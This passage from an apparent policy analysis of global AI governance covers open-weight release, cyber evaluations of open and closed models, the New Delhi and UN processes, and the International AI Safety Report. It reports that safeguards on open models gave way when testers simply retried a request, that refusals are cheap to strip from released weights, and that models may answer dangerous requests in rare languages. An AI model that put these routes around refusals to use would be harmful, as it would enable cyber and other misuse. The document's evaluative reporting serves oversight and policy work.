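Under this policy, a competitor's release can change how DeepSeek classifies its own model. If Alibaba publishes a stronger open model in March, a DeepSeek model that needed committee approval in February may no longer need it, even with the same abilities. The red lines at the top tier could prevent such changes if DeepSeek has fixed them independently of its rivals. DeepSeek also tests candidates for open release without the safeguards of its online service. This is appropriate because downstream users will not have those safeguards either.

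Official rules also contain moving baselines. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice need not protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but it means that one company's release can reduce another company's duties. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology has the opposite weakness. Sooner or later every good model will exceed it, including models that add nothing to what is already freely available.

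### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models match the best closed models only after a delay, defenders can use that time to find and repair weaknesses with the closed models before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. Several groups have tried to measure the delay.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it measured the time since the leading model was last not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. This method favours open models because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring a higher estimated score raises the average delay to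 six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

The average difference in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance and make the gap look larger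 than it is.

A general index is a poor guide to any particular danger, so AISI measured cyber abilities separately in July 2026. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically trained novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, performed about as well as the leading closed models of February, putting it four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so the exercise was easier than an attack on a well-protected company.

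AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. It may widen again, because the newer comparison included closed models only up to February 2026, and two closed models released that April made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work when it was released, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

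These estimates are reasonably consistent, given that they use different tests, but they don't settle whether to restrict open models. If open models trail by six months, supporters of release can argue that they add nothing to what the best closed models can already do, while opponents can reply that today's most dangerous abilities will be available to everyone, without safeguards, within six months.

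The delay also does not show whether the trailing models are harmless. So far open models have stayed behind the frontier, as British officials expected in 2023. But Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Weak safeguards, and help for defenders

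The safeguards on recent open models were largely no obstacle in AISI's cyber tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied when testers tried again. The British and American institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model outperformed earlier open models at offensive cyber work, and its safeguards did not block that work. These safeguards failed even though no one had removed them, so part of the problem is how developers trained the models. Better training would help against casual misuse, but less against someone willing to modify the weights.

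Closed models are not secure either. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of adversarial cyber requests, but OpenAI, unlike the developer of an open-weight model, can correct the weakness for every user at once.

Criminals already use open models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, cites a finding by researchers at the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This is evidence of misuse but not of marginal risk, since the hackers might have managed with another model. They may have chosen DeepSeek's partly for its price. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long network exercises cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

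Defenders can use cheap models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considered this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos is more convincing about organisations with few technical staff, but Delangue may well be right about companies like Hugging Face, which can put a new tool to work during an attack. Whether release adds to risk or reduces it therefore depends partly on who the victims are, and the answer could be different for biology, where defenders can't respond to a new pathogen by installing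 a software update.

*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian US think tank, argues that government restrictions are currently the greater danger because they could harm innovation and liberty. It denies that open models are inherently dangerous and says that cybersecurity concerns apply to AI in general. Many risks do apply to AI in general, but this argument leaves out the one feature particular to open weights, which is that nobody can withdraw them after release.

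### What governments want from openness

The United States has gone from monitoring open models to promoting them. President Biden's administration declined to restrict them in 2024, and its January 2025 export rule covered the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. President Trump's administration rescinded that rule. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) encourages open-source and open-weight AI but leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. The plan calls for leading open models "founded on American values" and says they have "geostrategic" value because they could become global standards (quoted in FedScoop, 2025).

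Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the move to create American open-source AI a surprise and a possible opportunity for middle powers such as Britain. The most likely reason for the move is competition with China. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's open-weight Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, but DeepSeek's January 2025 reasoning model showed that they no longer needed to. American officials then had to consider that the rest of the world might build on Chinese models. Security has since returned to US policy, but unevenly. CAISI tests Chinese open models, while The Next Web reported that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covered only certain closed models as of August 2026.

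China has moved further, and in the opposite direction. Its vice-minister asked for open-source AI at Bletchley, and its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supported both cross-border open-source communities, as a way to lower the cost of using AI, and safety guidelines for them. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping again told an international audience to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also demanded "security and controllability" in the same speech, and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

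On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed restricting exports of the country's most advanced models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would be covered if it met any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* also reports a condition about training on "important data". No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, while four had reached the parameter threshold. The top-ten threshold is relative, like the Bletchley definition of the frontier, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

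The draft does not amount to a ban on open weights. It exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule is final. It also promises automatic licences or other simple procedures for exports involving open-source AI, The Straits Times reports. It was still unclear whether publishing new weights online would count as an export.

The ministry's public explanation was that non-state actors could misuse the technology to attack critical infrastructure, and that AI must remain under human control. Ministers in Seoul described two similar dangers in a statement that China did not join, although that statement was about chemical and biological weapons. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. Both motives could be real, and neither requires China to stop releasing older or weaker models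 openly.

Chinese companies responded before the rule took effect. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models, and Alibaba introduced its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since a company can charge more easily for a model that customers cannot download.

France has a domestic reason to defend openness, because its leading AI company, Mistral AI, built its reputation on open-weight models. In November 2023, while the EU was finishing its AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final Act is a compromise that exempts many open models from some duties, and its recitals describe open-source AI as a source of research and growth for Europe.

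India is mostly interested in independence. In January 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices, because of the risk to confidential data. Within days, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. These decisions are consistent, because open weights let India use a rival's technology without sending the rival any data. India also subsidises domestic developers so that it will not have to rely on Chinese or American releases.

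Britain has few leading developers apart from the American-owned Google DeepMind, and its government has avoided choosing a side. In 2025 it announced a Meta-funded fellowship for engineers to build public-sector tools with open models. A year later AISI acknowledged "real benefits" but warned that openly releasing models with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk. It recommended combining several partial protections and did not propose a ban.

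A country's position in the market seems to explain much of this. Openness helps a company that is behind win users and trust that it could not win by selling the best product. ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers this way, and Beijing proposed its controls as their models approached the frontier. Washington began to promote openness after Chinese models had become popular. The timing may be a coincidence, since the models also became more dangerous in those months. But if governments do adjust their view of openness to their country's position, an agreement on release might last only until those positions change.

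### Two phrases on openness

One text could accommodate such different interests because its wording on openness is loose. The Paris statement refers to "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". France could cite that phrase in support of Mistral's business strategy, and China could later require an export licence for the same kind of model and call that its framework. The statement does not specify whether "open" means publishing only the weights or also the code and information about the training data, so companies that release only weights and campaigners who demand full disclosure can both cite it.

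The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 is more cautious, saying that open-source AI applications and other accessible approaches can, where appropriate, help AI to spread across sectors. An application is a product built on a model, and its code can be public even if the model is closed. A government that opposes releasing the weights of powerful models could therefore endorse the sentence, while another could read "applications" broadly enough to include models. "Other accessible approaches" might also cover a cheap subscription to a closed American service. This loose wording helps to explain how the United States could endorse a text centred on access, though stronger language about openness would also have been consistent with its Action Plan.

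Neither phrase says what should happen when a model is both open and dangerous. The EU has had to answer that question in law.

### One threshold for open and closed models

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of an open-source model does not have to write the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to businesses using their models. This exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. The Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations, is the same for open and closed models. Meta reports that it used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights it published in 2024, which puts the model above the threshold.

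A threshold based on training size can miss the more capable model, however. According to Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 of 2023 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148 after an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, yet only the older, much weaker model is over the threshold. The European Commission can correct this by designating the newer model, if it acts in time. According to Recital 112 of the Act, compliance measures may be harder to implement after a model has been released openly.

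Once a model counts as a systemic risk, its developer has the same four duties whether the model is open or closed, but the developer of an open model cannot carry them out in the same way as the developer of a closed one.

| Duty | Closed model in use | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | The developer can test again and change what users receive | The developer can test again but cannot change existing copies |
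| Reduce systemic risks | It can filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model | It must rely on measures taken before release, some of which users can remove |
| Report serious incidents | It can look for them in its own records | It depends on victims, researchers or the press |
| Protect the model | It guards the weights against theft | It has no secret weights left to guard |

Applying one risk threshold equally can therefore lead to different decisions on open and closed versions of the same model. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with it. An open release would lead to an average of 0.1 disasters a year, or one every ten years. If a closed version has safeguards that stop 95% of the attempts, the average falls to 0.005 a year. A government with a limit of 0.01 a year would allow the closed version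 and forbid the open one, although both have the same parameters and abilities. The government would be applying the same limit to both, though critics could still call this discrimination against openness.

The choice of baseline can reverse the decision. If those 1,000 people would cause 0.095 disasters a year with the open models that already exist, the new release adds only 0.005, which is within the limit. Governments could agree on the test, the capability and the number, and still disagree about whether to count the total harm or only the harm the release adds.

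A capability threshold can work equally well for open and closed models if it is used only to decide which ones need close examination before release. The release decision must then consider safeguards, and for an open model that means asking which of them would still work against a hostile user. The EU's code of practice allows for this because it calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to retrain the model and that take account of the developer's release strategy.

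The Act does less to regulate a downloaded model once someone modifies it. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so it generally doesn't make someone a new provider.

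## New Delhi, February 2026: development priorities and a declaration without the word risk

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was far larger than the first. Time reported that hundreds of thousands of people came, and Brookings described the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. In April, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the summits' focus had moved from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration contains less about danger than earlier summit texts, and more governments endorsed it than any of them.

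### Seven initiatives, all voluntary

The declaration has seven themes, which India called *chakras*, each with at least one initiative. The table is based on the final text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Theme | Main initiative | What the endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "Take note" of it |
| Economic growth | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI | "Take note" of it |
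| Security and trust | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks | "Recognize" its development |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "Take note" of it |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience | "Take note" of its development |
| Skills | Principles for reskilling, and a workforce playbook | "Take note" of them |
| Energy efficiency | Principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI | "Recognize" that they "would guide us" |

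The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in fewer than 1,000 words. In United Nations practice, "takes note of" has expressed neither approval nor disapproval since 2001, and government lawyers probably read it the same way here. The sentence on energy efficiency comes closest to a promise, but in it the governments only expect guidance from non-binding principles.

The Trusted AI Commons comes closest to a shared test for models, since it is meant to include benchmarks. But the endorsers describe it as a resource that everyone can "adapt to their contexts". If India and Brazil each adapt a benchmark, both may get a more useful test, but their results will no longer be comparable.

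### From "risks" to "security aspects"

The final text does not contain the terms "risk", "safety", "frontier", "human rights", "harm", "misuse" or "governance". It touches on danger only in the paragraph on secure and trusted AI, where governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

At Bletchley Park, governments had affirmed that it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks" and of actions to address them. The New Delhi sentence is similar enough that its drafters may have started from the older one, replacing the risks with "security aspects", dropping the actions, and changing "especially urgent" to "remains important".

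The new phrase is also harder to interpret. The "security aspects" of AI could include a model that helps someone attack a power grid, but the same sentence also stresses "security in AI systems", which usually means protecting the systems from hackers. A government worried only about stolen data could endorse the whole paragraph. The declaration therefore lacks even a clear name for a danger, one of the five parts of a full definition, whereas the Paris statement at least named risks to the integrity of information.

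The text does not help a government decide whether a particular model is dangerous. Brookings took the paragraph as a sign that safety still played a part in the discussions in New Delhi, which may be true.

It is unclear who was responsible for the wording. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February already contained the security paragraph word for word, so the paragraph omitted risks at least nine days before the declaration's date. The Council labelled that draft "revised", which means an earlier version existed. Neither that version nor any report of who asked for changes seems to have become public. India may never have included the word "risk". The wording fits the host's priorities, but it also fits those of the United States, whose vice-president had told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

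### How many endorsed it

Reported counts of endorsers range from 88 to 91, and the latest official list has 92. Organisations and late endorsers account for the differences.

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) listed 88 endorsers of the AI Impact Summit declaration on the day of publication: 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh joined next, and one copy of the declaration shows the resulting 89 names. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU, which is the same list without the agricultural fund. Colombia appears only in the latest version, which lists 90 countries and the two organisations.

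India wanted many signatories for the declaration. Before publication, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, predicted at least 70, according to Time. The government later said it had delayed the declaration by a day to maximise the number, the Oman Observer reported. The preamble of the 10 February draft left a blank for the number of countries. The final version omits the number, so nobody had to correct the text each time a country joined.

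### Why rivals could endorse the same text

The United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel, Britain and the EU all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Russia and Iran had endorsed none of the earlier summit declarations. So many rivals could agree partly because the text calls for no action from any of them. It also contains assurances about "respecting national sovereignty" and "national laws".

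The United States endorsed the declaration a day after the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said on the Friday of the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." But the declaration does not contain the word "governance". It also omits "inclusive", "sustainable" and "United Nations", the kind of wording that press reports had linked to the American refusal in Paris. In the paragraph on security, governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which is close to American policy. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, wrote that the endorsement signalled a global shift towards voluntary safety measures. The American position had hardly shifted, however, as the main change since Paris was in the text.

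China was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, Time's report from New Delhi. China still endorsed the declaration, and some of the language suited it well. In the section on science, governments recognise that "removing structural barriers" to research infrastructure can help scientists across countries. China, Russia and Iran could read that as a criticism of American restrictions on chip exports, while the United States could take the barriers to be a shortage of electricity or trained staff. The text allows both readings, but it is a guess that any of these governments read it that way.

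Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. Britain said it declined the Paris statement because the text was weak on global governance and security, but the New Delhi declaration offers no clarity on global governance and mentions security in only one vague paragraph. If those objections had been decisive in Paris, they should have stopped Britain from endorsing this declaration too. Britain and the United States declined together in Paris and endorsed together in New Delhi, so the suspicion that Britain was following Washington in Paris looks stronger. Britain may also have wanted to please India, or may have decided that a text with so little in it was not worth refusing.

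The EU gave up more than most participants in New Delhi. It regularly asks for human rights language in AI texts but accepted a declaration without any. China had made the opposite concession in Paris, where it accepted such language.

Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed New Delhi's, so the weakening of the language from "catastrophic harm" to "security aspects" does not reflect a different set of governments. It also does not show that these governments changed their minds about frontier AI, because they accepted the host's text both times.

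### The case for putting access first

For many developing states, being shut out of AI is already a harm. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China. According to Brookings, a UN scientific panel found in July 2026 that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves around 10% for everyone else. Some 2.2 billion people do not use the internet.

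Language is part of the same problem. A farmer or nurse who speaks only a language that models handle badly gets a worse or wrong answer from a system that works well in English. Jobs are also part of it, because automation could remove work that poorer countries do for richer ones. India's software and outsourcing companies employ millions of people, many of whom do work, such as coding and customer support, that AI systems already partly do.

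Even countries that can afford access worry about dependence, since a supplier or its government can withdraw the service, and recent events have given them some reason to worry. In July 2026, a Brookings article argued that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. In October, China proposed export restrictions on its own most advanced models.

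The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, described a meeting on the UN process at which some experts argued that countries cannot effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build. The claim is too strong if taken literally, because many countries regulate aircraft or medicines that they import. But those regulators can draw on decades of shared standards and test data. A health ministry that wants to check a foreign AI model today may lack both the engineers and the computing power to do so, and would then have to rely on the developer's word or another government's.

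Poorer countries have a large stake in safety, because an engineered pathogen would spread across borders and do the most damage where hospitals are weak. A government with no frontier developer to regulate and little influence over those abroad could accept this and still put access first, because it can do something about its own universities, data centres and schools. It may therefore give frontier risk a low priority because it can do little about it, even if it thinks the danger is serious.

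But if every government without a frontier company leaves the most dangerous models to the governments that have one, agreement on frontier safety will depend on a few states, and the others will have little say in any rules that follow.

### Differences within the Global South

The New Delhi list shows that developing states do not act as a bloc. Twelve African countries endorsed the declaration, up from three at Bletchley Park but still fewer than a quarter of the continent's governments. South Africa, Pakistan, Argentina, Vietnam and Malaysia are missing. So is Nigeria, which had endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement and helped to found the public-interest platform announced in Paris. None of these countries appears to have explained its absence, and some may not have sent anyone with authority to endorse the declaration.

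Developing countries that want more computing power also seem to disagree about which great power to get it from. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and would host in Shanghai. A few weeks earlier, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama were among ten new partners in Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

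At the UN meeting in Geneva that July, countries also differed on values. EJIL: Talk! reported that Uruguay referred to AI "grounded in international human rights law", while the joint statement of its own bloc, the Group of 77 and China, did not mention human rights.

Campaigners from developing countries asked for things that few of their governments had requested. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a written submission to the UN, calls for agreed definitions of "AI red lines", meaning uses that are unacceptable because of their risks to human rights, democracy and well-being. The experts in the OECD's threshold survey had used the same term for capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Police use of facial recognition on a crowd might cross the Alliance's kind of red line even if the model is years behind the frontier. A model that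 can copy itself to other computers might cross the OECD's kind before anyone has used it. A government that announced its support for "red lines" would therefore have to specify whether it meant uses or capabilities.

The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) starts from a principle of climate law, "common but differentiated responsibilities". All states share a duty, but those that contributed most to the problem must do more. The Forum bases its argument on "extractivism in the digital economy", and says the South bears a disproportionate share of the long-term burden. It also asks for protection of local and indigenous knowledge. For frontier AI, the principle might mean that the United States and China pay for testing and for access elsewhere, but neither has shown any sign of accepting that.

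### What 1,500 submissions put first

The UN collected those submissions during six months of consultations before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It received more than 1,500 from organisations and individuals in every region. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

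The result fits the New Delhi declaration, which only governments endorsed and which is devoted mostly to access and skills. But the respondents chose themselves, so the result should not be treated as a poll. ITU did not report how many respondents came from each group or separate rich governments from poor ones. Most UN members are developing states, so they could have determined the governments' ranking if they replied in proportion to their numbers. But the EU also asked for capacity-building, as well as responsible innovation, human rights and compatible rules, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*.

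A ranking also does not show how far apart the groups were, since a government that put capacity-building first could have put safety second. The two categories overlap, because training officials to test a model builds capacity and serves safety.

Even with these limits, the finding counts against the idea that only a few rich countries care about safety, because the non-government respondents came from all regions. It also suggests that a text that only governments negotiate may give safety less weight than one that other groups help negotiate. Non-government groups can put safety first more easily because they have no budget for data centres or schools to defend.

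### What the UN dialogue produced

The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva. That was about 70 more countries than had endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who chaired the meeting with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that many states had been "eager to finally have a say".

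UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more than the summits had. According to a UN transcript, a speaker on the second day recalled that Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, which correspond roughly to a threshold and a test. Guterres also proposed a child safety pledge, guaranteed access for developing countries, and renewable energy for all AI data centres by 2030. The American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty, while the EU speaker warned against a race to the bottom.

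No declaration came out of the meeting. López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI has great promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
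- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The United Nations had planned the meeting around four themes. Those on opportunities, divides and human rights each have a counterpart among the areas of convergence, but the theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI does not. The fourth area includes compatible approaches to governance, which had been part of that theme, but not baselines for frontier systems. The chairs seem to have heard plenty of support for cooperation but much less for any particular standard.

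Human rights featured more prominently here than in New Delhi, perhaps partly because no government had to endorse the summary. The chairs could therefore record a broad trend even though some blocs had left human rights out of their statements. Protecting children also gave governments with different values something specific to agree on, since they share an idea of who is at risk, which they lack for frontier AI.

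Opinions on the meeting were mixed. At a Brookings discussion two weeks later, several participants called it a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape global AI governance. Others found it abstract. EJIL: Talk! noted that the statements contained very little about a forum to stop AI from becoming a threat to peace and security, and considered access to the technology the theme most likely to produce commitments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argued that the UN's main strength, its inclusion of every country, makes the process legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

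The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The new co-chairs will come from South Korea, which hosted the summit where ministers promised to work on thresholds, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas. The General Assembly has so far authorised no session after that, so this may be their last chance.

### The companies' New Delhi commitments

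Vaishnaw also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names four Indian participants, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, alongside global frontier firms. The word "frontier", which is absent from the governments' declaration, has a looser meaning in the title of the companies' commitments than in the Bletchley definition, since none of the four Indian developers was known for a model that would meet that definition.

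The companies promised to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments can judge its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to strengthen the evaluation of their models in different languages and cultures. Neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities, and Time noted that the commitments made no overt mention of the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate on risk. In Seoul, companies had agreed to set thresholds for severe risk.

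The promise about languages is the more original of the two. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called it the first of its kind and credited years of research and advocacy, but noted that it is nonbinding. The companies presented it as a matter of access, but it could also improve safety. A model may refuse dangerous requests in English but answer them in a language that was rare in its training data, such as Amharic, and a tester who checks only English could miss this. Governments that want better service for their citizens and governments that fear misuse therefore both have reason to ask for tests in more languages.

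Someone must still decide what to do with the scores from a test of this kind. If a medical chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly in English but 65% in Bengali, one health ministry might ban its use in Bengali, while another might accept it as better than no doctor.

It is hard to judge whether the companies have kept their promises, because some leading developers were already doing part of what the commitments describe. Anthropic had published anonymised data on the use of its Claude models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of how people use ChatGPT that September. More reports from these companies would fit the commitments but would not show that the summit caused them. Better evidence would be usage data from a company that had never published any, or test results in languages that a developer had previously ignored.

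### Plans for Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit seven weeks after the UN Dialogue meets in New York. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of the CERN laboratory, to carry out its aims for the summit. It expects to spend about 6 million Swiss francs and has said that sponsors may not exert undue influence on the event. Critics had raised that concern about companies' role at Bletchley Park.

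NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that the Swiss have set two priorities. One is AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, which continues New Delhi's emphasis. The other is the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". This brings safety back, but it is unclear whether "use" also covers how companies develop and test frontier models. Some of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 happened during testing, before anyone outside the company had used the model.

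Switzerland also wants to establish "stable and effective processes" for international talks on AI governance, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). Each host has been free to drop its predecessor's unfinished work, as France did with the Seoul thresholds, and a permanent process could address this weakness. The United States would probably resist such a process if it looked like global governance. The published priorities do not mention thresholds for severe risk or a common test for frontier models, but governments have yet to negotiate the summit's text.

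## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel: experts describe the risks

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 omits the word "risk", but earlier that month governments had received a long report devoted almost entirely to the risks of AI. They had welcomed a plan for a scientific report on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition, describes eight risks and the evidence for each. Another group, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first assessment in July 2026. Both groups work under rules that keep them from telling governments what to do.

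### Who writes the Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and has final responsibility for it. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers use the comments "where appropriate". Because the advisers give only technical feedback, no government can veto a sentence, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views. Governments back the report by nominating reviewers, which commits them to very little.

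The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its chapter on risk management describes methods such as testing and incident reporting and assesses how well they work, but leaves the choice to governments.

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. The countries are the original endorsers of the Bletchley Declaration, minus the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. The United States had nominated an adviser for the earlier editions. It doesn't seem to have explained its absence publicly, but the absence fits the Trump administration's wider rejection of global governance.

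The United States and China have most of the frontier AI developers, and they took part in the report in different ways. Although the US government did not support it, many of the report's writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. The Chinese government supported the report, and Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao served as senior advisers, but no Chinese company is on the list of industry reviewers.

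### Eight risks in three groups

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about.

- Malicious use: a person intends the harm. The four risks are criminal content such as scams and fake intimate images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: a system fails. This group covers unreliable output and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: the harm comes from widespread use across society. This group covers disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

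The interim report, published in May 2024 before the Seoul summit, already used these three groups, but it also covered bias, the global AI divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explains that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to complement the new UN panel. The change leaves more room for the dangers that scientists understand least, but the AI divide, the first concern of many developing countries, no longer has its own section among the risks.

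When experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report usually describes the range of opinion without naming who holds which view. It says that some economists expect new work to offset job losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. It presents four OECD scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and leaves open whether cyberattackers or defenders will gain more from AI. This approach avoids implying false agreement, but readers can't tell whether the disagreements follow national lines.

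### A panel with a wider mandate

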